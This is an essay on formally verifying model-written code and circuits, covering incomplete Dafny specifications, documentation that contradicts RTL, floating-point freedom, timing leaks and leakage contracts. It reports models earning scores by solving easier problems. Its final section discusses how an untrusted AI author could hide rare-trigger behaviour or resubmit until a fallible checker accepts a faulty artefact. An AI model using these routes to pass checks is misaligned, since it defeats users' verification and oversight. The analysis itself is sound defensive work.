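The first line of the body chooses an arbitrary integer, and the next line restricts it to values that satisfy the postcondition. Dafny must then prove that the chosen value equals the result of `Max`. The proof fails because, for a = 3 and b = 5, the program returns 5 but the postcondition also allows 3. Adding `max >= b` would still allow 100, so the postcondition must also require the result to be one of the inputs.

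When Dafny analyses a method call, it uses the method's postcondition and ignores its body. The check therefore compares two values that both satisfy the specification. If they must always be equal, the specification allows at most one output, and ordinary verification has already shown that the program's output is allowed.

Many older benchmarks score poorly on this test, with 76.22% for DafnySynthesis, 61.29% for CloverBench and 43.09% for DafnyBench, although DafnyBench was not designed to have complete specifications. Zeng and colleagues also examined 50 expert-written programs from DafnySynthesis and found problems in 14. In 12 of these, the postcondition did not fully determine the output. The team repaired eight.

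### Where the equivalence score fails

Some specifications reasonably allow more than one output. One DafnySynthesis program collects the even numbers in an array, and its postcondition does not fix their order. This specification fails the test, but it is enough for a user who doesn't care about the order.

Another program searches an array for the first odd number and returns whether it found one and at what position. The original postcondition did not specify the position when there is no odd number, so Zeng and colleagues repaired it by requiring the position to equal the array's length in that case. The program then passed, but a caller who sees that the search failed would normally ignore the position. A strict equivalence check between circuits has the same problem when it compares outputs that no other circuit uses.

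A program can also fail to score because the proof is too hard for Dafny, which may run out of time on either statement even if both are true. The percentages for the older benchmarks are therefore lower bounds.

More seriously, a program can earn the score while solving the wrong problem, because the score measures whether the program matches its specification, without checking either against the user's request. For example, if `Max` always returns 0 and its postcondition is `result == 0`, the program and specification match perfectly.

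Zeng and colleagues report a less obvious case. The task was to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament bracket. The model's program returned 2^(n−1) for n players, which is the number of possible sets of results for the n − 1 matches in a fixed bracket. Its postcondition required the same number, so the program and postcondition were equivalent. The program also passed 85% of the model-written tests for the task.

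To catch such errors, the team added a comparison with the original request. Grok 4 translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, and Claude 4 judges whether the two descriptions match. For the tournament, the translation correctly described a count of match results, and its agreement with the request was scored 5 out of 100. But the published explanation for this score discusses ski resorts and mountain revenues, which appear in neither description, so it may belong to another task. This step depends on a model's judgment, so it is less certain than the proof.

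Claude 4 Sonnet passed both steps on 75.81% of CloverBench's problems but on none of the benchmark's new synthetic problems, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score on the new problems, at 2.65%, but often by solving a simpler problem than the one assigned. These models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at proofs. A stronger prover would reduce the number of missed scores but would not stop a model from choosing an easier problem.

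### Documentation that contradicts the reference circuit

Hardware proofs can be vacuous too. An assertion about a circuit often has the form "if A happens, B must follow". If A can never happen, a model checker proves the assertion regardless of what B is. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) therefore count a proof only if the tool also confirms that the circuit can reach A.

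One system looks for bugs in circuits that have passed all their tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the circuit's documentation and a record of its signals during the tests, but not the RTL, and reports behaviour that seems to contradict the documentation. The model then writes assertions, which a formal tool checks. Its developers evaluated the system on four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

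The evaluation used 68 versions of these blocks with planted bugs that changed the circuit's behaviour during the tests without making any test fail. For 41 of them, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty circuit and was proved non-vacuously on the original. Given only the documentation and signal names, the same model found 11.

The team also ran the first stage on the four original blocks, without planted bugs. It produced nine reports, and the researchers confirmed that all nine described real contradictions between the documentation and the RTL. Six concern the same problem in different channels and outputs, so there are four separate contradictions:

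| Block | Documentation | RTL |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse generator | A register delays the output by one cycle | The output has no such register |
| Pattern generator | Disabling a channel resets it and returns its outputs to their inactive levels | A channel disabled before its pattern ends stays active |
| Serial interface | An internal counter stays at zero when idle | The counter keeps its last value, but the timing is the same |
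| Random number generator | The circuit acknowledges a request after software has read all the data | It acknowledges the request once the data are ready |

The contradictions vary in importance. The counter in the serial interface is internal, and its value does not affect the timing, so correcting the documentation would probably be enough. The pattern generator's behaviour matters more, because a programmer who disables a channel may expect its outputs to change at once.

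These conflicts complicate any benchmark that gives a model the documentation and checks its design against the RTL, because the check cannot show which behaviour the designers wanted. A pattern generator that resets when disabled, as documented, would fail the equivalence check, while one that copied the RTL would pass despite contradicting the documentation.

The same question applies to the study's own error count. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 86 failed on the original circuits, and the team counted them as false positives. All 31 false positives for the pattern generator came from the contradiction about disabled channels. These assertions correctly express what the documentation requires, and count as errors only because the team treated the RTL as correct.

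## What an exact functional specification leaves undecided

A correct reference and a complete proof still leave some properties of a design undecided. Two circuits with identical outputs can differ in speed and power use, and even IEEE 754 sometimes permits more than one output. These gaps matter most when the user does not trust the author, who may choose the worst option the specification allows.

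### Counting the permitted outputs

A specification can be treated as a relation S between inputs and outputs. The pair (x, y) belongs to S if y is an acceptable output for the input x. If S(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for x, the specification's freedom on x is

F(x) = log2 |S(x)| bits,

where |S(x)| is the number of outputs in the set. If the set is empty, no implementation can meet the specification.

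In the earlier task of returning a list's largest element, suppose all numbers are integers from 0 to 255. For the list [5, 3, 7], the weak postcondition "at least as large as every element" allows 249 outputs, from 7 to 255. That is about 7.96 bits of freedom, almost as much as the 8 bits of a specification that allows any output. If the output must also be an element of the list, only 7 is allowed, and the freedom falls to log2 1 = 0 bits.

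Many implementations can still exist when a specification leaves the designer no choice over the output. An 8-bit adder can pass the carry from one bit to the next, compute several carries at once, or look up the answer in a table of 65,536 entries. All of these designs match the same deterministic reference.

If the choices for different inputs are independent, the number of functions that meet the specification is the product of |S(x)| over all inputs x, and its logarithm is the sum of F(x) over the same inputs. One free bit on each of an adder's 65,536 input pairs therefore permits 2^65,536 functions.

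The measure does not reflect how much a choice matters. One free bit that unlocks a door is more important than ten that are never read. The measure also depends on what counts as output. If a specification fixes a divider's result but allows it to take anywhere from 1 to 32 cycles, the result has zero bits of freedom and the timing has 5.

### The bits of a NaN

According to the abstract of the current floating-point standard (IEEE, 2019), the inputs, operations and formats uniquely determine all numerical results and exceptions. But a NaN is not a number, and the standard does not specify what its sign and significand mean.

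Dividing zero by zero must return a quiet NaN, which passes through most later operations without raising an exception. The standard says this NaN "should" carry diagnostic information, but it defines "should" as a recommendation. For most operations, it also leaves the sign of a NaN result open. The design documents of the programming language Rust divide a NaN into a sign, a quiet bit and a payload. In half precision, this gives the following layout:

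| Field | Bits | Value in a quiet NaN |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | Free |
| Exponent | 5 | All ones |
| Quiet bit | 1 | 1 |
| Payload | 9 | Free |

Half precision has 2 × 2^9 = 1,024 quiet NaN encodings, so a specification that requires only "a quiet NaN" leaves 10 bits free. It leaves 23 bits free in single precision and 52 in double precision.

The choice is narrower if an input is already a NaN. *NaN payload propagation* (Fog, 2018) explains that the 2008 version of the standard recommends returning one of the input NaNs but does not specify which. If two input NaNs have different payloads, the result can have either payload and either sign, which leaves 2 bits of freedom. Fog found that processors differ in which NaN they return. When adding two quiet NaNs, Intel's older x87 instructions return the second and its SSE instructions return the first. A compiler may also swap the operands,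 so the same program can produce different payloads on the same machine.

RISC-V defines which NaN to return. Unless the manual specifies otherwise, every NaN result has a positive sign and an empty payload, which is 7e00 in hexadecimal for half precision. Krste Asanović writes in *RISC-V's canonical NaN* that the designers considered preserving payloads but found no portable use that justified the extra hardware.

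A C reference such as SoftFloat also determines which NaN is returned, but its versions for different processors follow different rules. Leighton (2019), in *berkeley-softfloat-3 implements different variants of IEEE754*, notes that the RISC-V version returns a fixed NaN, while the Intel version preserves some information from the inputs.

### When to signal underflow

The standard also leaves open when to detect underflow. A result is tiny if it is nonzero but closer to zero than the smallest normal number. Designers of binary arithmetic may test for this before or after rounding. The C++ reference page *tinyness before* gives a double-precision example, which works in half precision as follows.

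1. Multiply the largest subnormal number, 1023 × 2^−24, by the next number above 1, which is 1 + 2^−10.
2. The exact product is about 1023.999 × 2^−24. This is just below the smallest normal number, 1024 × 2^−24, so a test before rounding signals underflow.
3. The product rounds to 1024 × 2^−24, so a test after rounding signals nothing.

Both designs return the same number and differ only in the underflow flag. The standard allows either flag value on this input, but it requires designers to use the same method for all binary operations. They therefore have one bit of freedom for the whole design, and adding up the freedom over all inputs would overstate it.

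Horne proposed in *Tininess Before Rounding* (2021) that the open processor architecture OpenRISC require the test for tininess before rounding. FloatLib, the Lean library by George and colleagues, tests after rounding. A check that includes the flags would report a mismatch between the two kinds of design.

The implementer may also decide whether a fused multiply-add signals an invalid operation when it multiplies zero by infinity and adds a quiet NaN.

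### What an equivalence check does not compare

A specification that fixes every output and flag still leaves a circuit's area, delay and power use open. The equivalent multipliers in the *FormalRTL* experiment differed in area and delay, and VerCore's agent built slow cores until its instructions included a speed target. Power use can depend on the data. A register that changes from 00000000 to 11111111 switches eight bits, while a change to 00000001 switches only one. Someone who measures the chip's power may therefore learn something about the values inside it.

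The check also ignores internal structure that does not affect the compared outputs. For example, a circuit may keep a copy of a secret key in a spare register after using it. This matters if someone can later read the register through a debugging port. If the reference has no such port, the script that pairs up the outputs may leave the port out of the comparison.

An exact functional specification also leaves undecided how a circuit behaves in states it cannot reach from reset. Suppose a traffic-light controller represents red, green and amber as 00, 01 and 10. One design returns to red from the unused state 11, and another stays in 11 forever. The two are equivalent from reset because neither can enter 11 in normal operation. But a voltage spike can flip a stored bit and turn 01 into 11, and then only the first design recovers.

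Assumptions about the input create the same kind of freedom. If a check of the 8-bit adder assumes that `a` is below 128, the adder can output any 8-bit value for each of the other 32,768 input pairs and still pass.

A proof about RTL also doesn't cover the steps that turn the RTL into a chip. Other tools convert the RTL into gates and then into a layout, and a factory makes the chip from the layout. Engineers can compare the gates with the RTL in another equivalence check, but they need physical tests or inspection to check that the finished chip matches the layout.

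### Timing that depends on the data

A functionally correct processor can still reveal secrets through its running time, because the instruction set does not limit the number of cycles an instruction takes. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor whose divisions take 32 cycles, except that dividing by 0 or 1 takes one cycle.

If a program divides by a secret number that is either 1 or 2, an attacker who cannot see the result can still identify the secret by measuring whether the division takes 1 cycle or 32.

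Model-written processors may be particularly prone to such shortcuts. The loop that produced BLOOM rewarded agents for shorter running times, and exiting a division early saves time without changing any result. This goal creates a risk of such a leak but does not show that BLOOM contains one.

#### The Zkt extension

Zkt is an optional RISC-V guarantee against this kind of leak. RISC-V's *Ratified Extensions* dates it to November 2021. A vendor that claims Zkt promises that the execution time of certain instructions does not depend on the data they process. The list in RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) includes addition, subtraction, bitwise logic, shifts, multiplication and the cryptographic instructions. It leaves out loads, stores, branches, division and floating-point arithmetic. Programmers must keep secret data away from instructions not on the list.

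Zkt does not prescribe how long an instruction takes. Multiplication may take three cycles or thirty, as long as the number does not depend on the operands. Processors may also merge or skip instructions if the decision to do so does not depend on operand values.

RISC-V's *Cryptography Extensions* defines the function of each encryption instruction with code in Sail, the language of the machine-readable RISC-V model, but states the timing requirement in an English sentence. A check against the Sail code therefore covers an instruction's result but not its timing.

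RISC-V describes testing for Zkt as "pragmatic and semi-formal", so a vendor can claim the guarantee without proving it. Zkt also does not cover attacks such as Spectre, in which instructions that the processor starts and later discards leave traces in the cache that reveal secret data.

Zkt excludes floating-point arithmetic, so it would not cover a multiplier like the ones from *FormalRTL*. RISC-V International may reconsider this exclusion if signature schemes that use floating-point numbers, such as Falcon, become important. *Manifest for RISC-V Constant Time Floating-Point Operations* (FPRox, 2026) is a personal proposal for an extension that covers floating-point operations.

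### Leakage contracts

A requirement like Zkt's does not fit the relation between inputs and outputs defined above. A multiplication may take three cycles or thirty. The fault appears only when comparing two runs shows that different secrets led to different times.

A hardware-software leakage contract makes this comparison precise by listing what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of a load or the outcome of a branch. Reineke's definition applies to any two starting states in which the caches, predictors and other hidden parts of the processor are the same. If both runs produce the same contract observations, the attacker's observations must also be the same.

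For the processor with the fast division, suppose the attacker can see when each instruction finishes. Different contracts then have these results:

| What a division may reveal | Does the processor satisfy the contract? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The dividend | No |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes |
| The whole divisor | Yes, but it permits more leakage than occurs |

If the processor satisfies the contract, a programmer only has to keep secrets out of what the contract reveals. A program that divides a secret number by 7 is safe under either of the last two contracts, because the divisor is always the same. Hardware alone cannot provide this safety. Reineke's example is a program that waits one second or 100 seconds, depending on a secret, and then returns 42. It leaks the secret on any reasonable processor.

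A leakage contract supplements the functional specification. If a core implements its instruction set correctly, engineers can check the contract using the core's own sequence of completed instructions, without comparing the core with the instruction set again. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) applies such a check to three RISC-V cores. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) expresses contracts in Sail, so the machine-readable model can describe both the results and the permitted leaks.

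*Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024) derives a contract from an existing core. Its experiments revealed undocumented leaks in Ibex and CVA6, two widely studied open cores. Reineke notes that the contract is based on a finite set of runs, so it may miss some leaks.

#### A proof of correctness and timing

Ordinary refinement is not enough to protect secrets, because a design can reveal them through the choices its specification leaves open. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives the example of an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its program and deal with something else. An instruction set usually lets the processor finish a few more instructions first. A processor that responds immediately only when a secret bit is 1 complies with the specification in every run, but its timing reveals the bit.

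Their solution is to require that public outputs depend only on public inputs. For a circuit σ without memory, they require functions f and g such that, for all inputs,

σ(public, secret) = (f(public), g(public, secret)).

The designer may choose any f, so the specification still allows many designs. But f does not take the secret input, so the public output cannot depend on that input.

For circuits with memory, the public output includes the cycle in which a result appears. For example, one multiplier finishes in one cycle if either operand is zero and takes n cycles otherwise. Its contract treats whether an operand is zero as public and everything else about the operands as secret. With two random 32-bit operands, a zero occurs about once in two billion multiplications, so the timing reveals very little. But if one operand is a single secret bit and the other is known to be nonzero, the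 timing reveals the bit.

Lau and colleagues proved functional correctness and secret-independent timing for a pipelined processor with branch prediction and interrupts. They combined this with a proof about the encryption program Salsa20 to get one theorem about the program running on the RTL. The theorem covers both known and unknown timing leaks because it concerns every signal on the processor's public interface in every cycle. It does not cover power use, timing differences within a cycle or attacks that require physical access.

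The processor supports only a small set of instructions and runs a single thread. Reineke reports that, so far, contract verification generally works only for fairly simple cores. Nobody has yet expressed Zkt's guarantee precisely as a leakage contract, partly because Zkt allows timing differences from instructions that the processor starts and later discards.

### Using work from an untrusted author

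*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that checking lets people use the work of AI systems they don't fully trust. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a simple program can check a proof even when it comes from an AI system its users don't understand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader approach with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

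Applied to a circuit or program, the argument has three premises.

1. The specification includes everything the user needs.
2. The checker accepts only artefacts that meet the specification.
3. Properties outside the specification cannot cause harm.

If all three hold, the author's identity and intentions make no difference.

#### How complete the specification is

A multiplier without memory comes close to the ideal case. If its reference is deterministic and correct, and a proof covers all inputs, a hostile author cannot change any output. When a specification permits several outputs for the same input, the author can choose among them, and F(x) limits how much information that choice can add to one output. For a half-precision NaN the limit is 10 bits, and RISC-V's fixed NaN reduces it to zero. Weak postconditions, like those in the Dafny audits, give the author far more choice.

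Tests are also weaker evidence when the code's author is not trusted, because the author can make a hidden behaviour depend on an event that almost never happens by chance. If it depends on one particular 64-bit value, a billion random tests have a chance of about 5 × 10^−11 of triggering it. A complete equivalence proof would rule out such a behaviour, but a bounded one might not.

#### How reliable the checker is

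Checkers make mistakes, and some kinds of code are especially hard for them. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight automatic verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of their definite verdicts was wrong. One task concerns the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows over the real numbers but falls slightly just above x = 15 in 32-bit arithmetic.

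An untrusted author can also try repeatedly. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one faulty artefact in 10,000. If a model submits 1,000 different faulty versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 9.5%. A model that learns from the checker's responses could have a higher chance. Users can limit the number of attempts, or require a proof that a small, separate program can check.

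Even a sound proof may not extend to the program that runs. For example, George and colleagues' proofs for FloatLib do not cover Lean's compiler, its runtime system or the processor's instructions.

#### Harm outside the specification

The fast divider can meet its functional specification exactly and still leak secrets through its timing. One remedy is to extend the specification, for example with a leakage contract. Another is to restrict where the divider is used. Its timing can reveal a secret only if it processes secrets and an untrusted party can measure how long it takes, so the same divider may be acceptable in a toy but dangerous in a payment card.

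Neither remedy shows that the list of possible harms is complete. Critics of provable safety make a similar point about AI systems in general. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and models rather than to the physical world, that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

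This objection is weaker for chips than for most of the physical world, because engineers design chips to behave like their digital models. It still applies to power use, deliberate interference and manufacturing, which those models usually leave out.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on how people use the system. Where possible, the model should allow for more behaviour than can really occur. For example, a proof about a processor can allow the memory to take any number of cycles to respond, so nobody has to predict the actual delay. The paper also allows the guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification, instead of a certainty.

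This approach can reject safe designs because it allows for some behaviour that never happens. It also helps only with effects the model includes. For example, a proof that holds for every memory delay does not show what an attacker could learn from the chip's power use.
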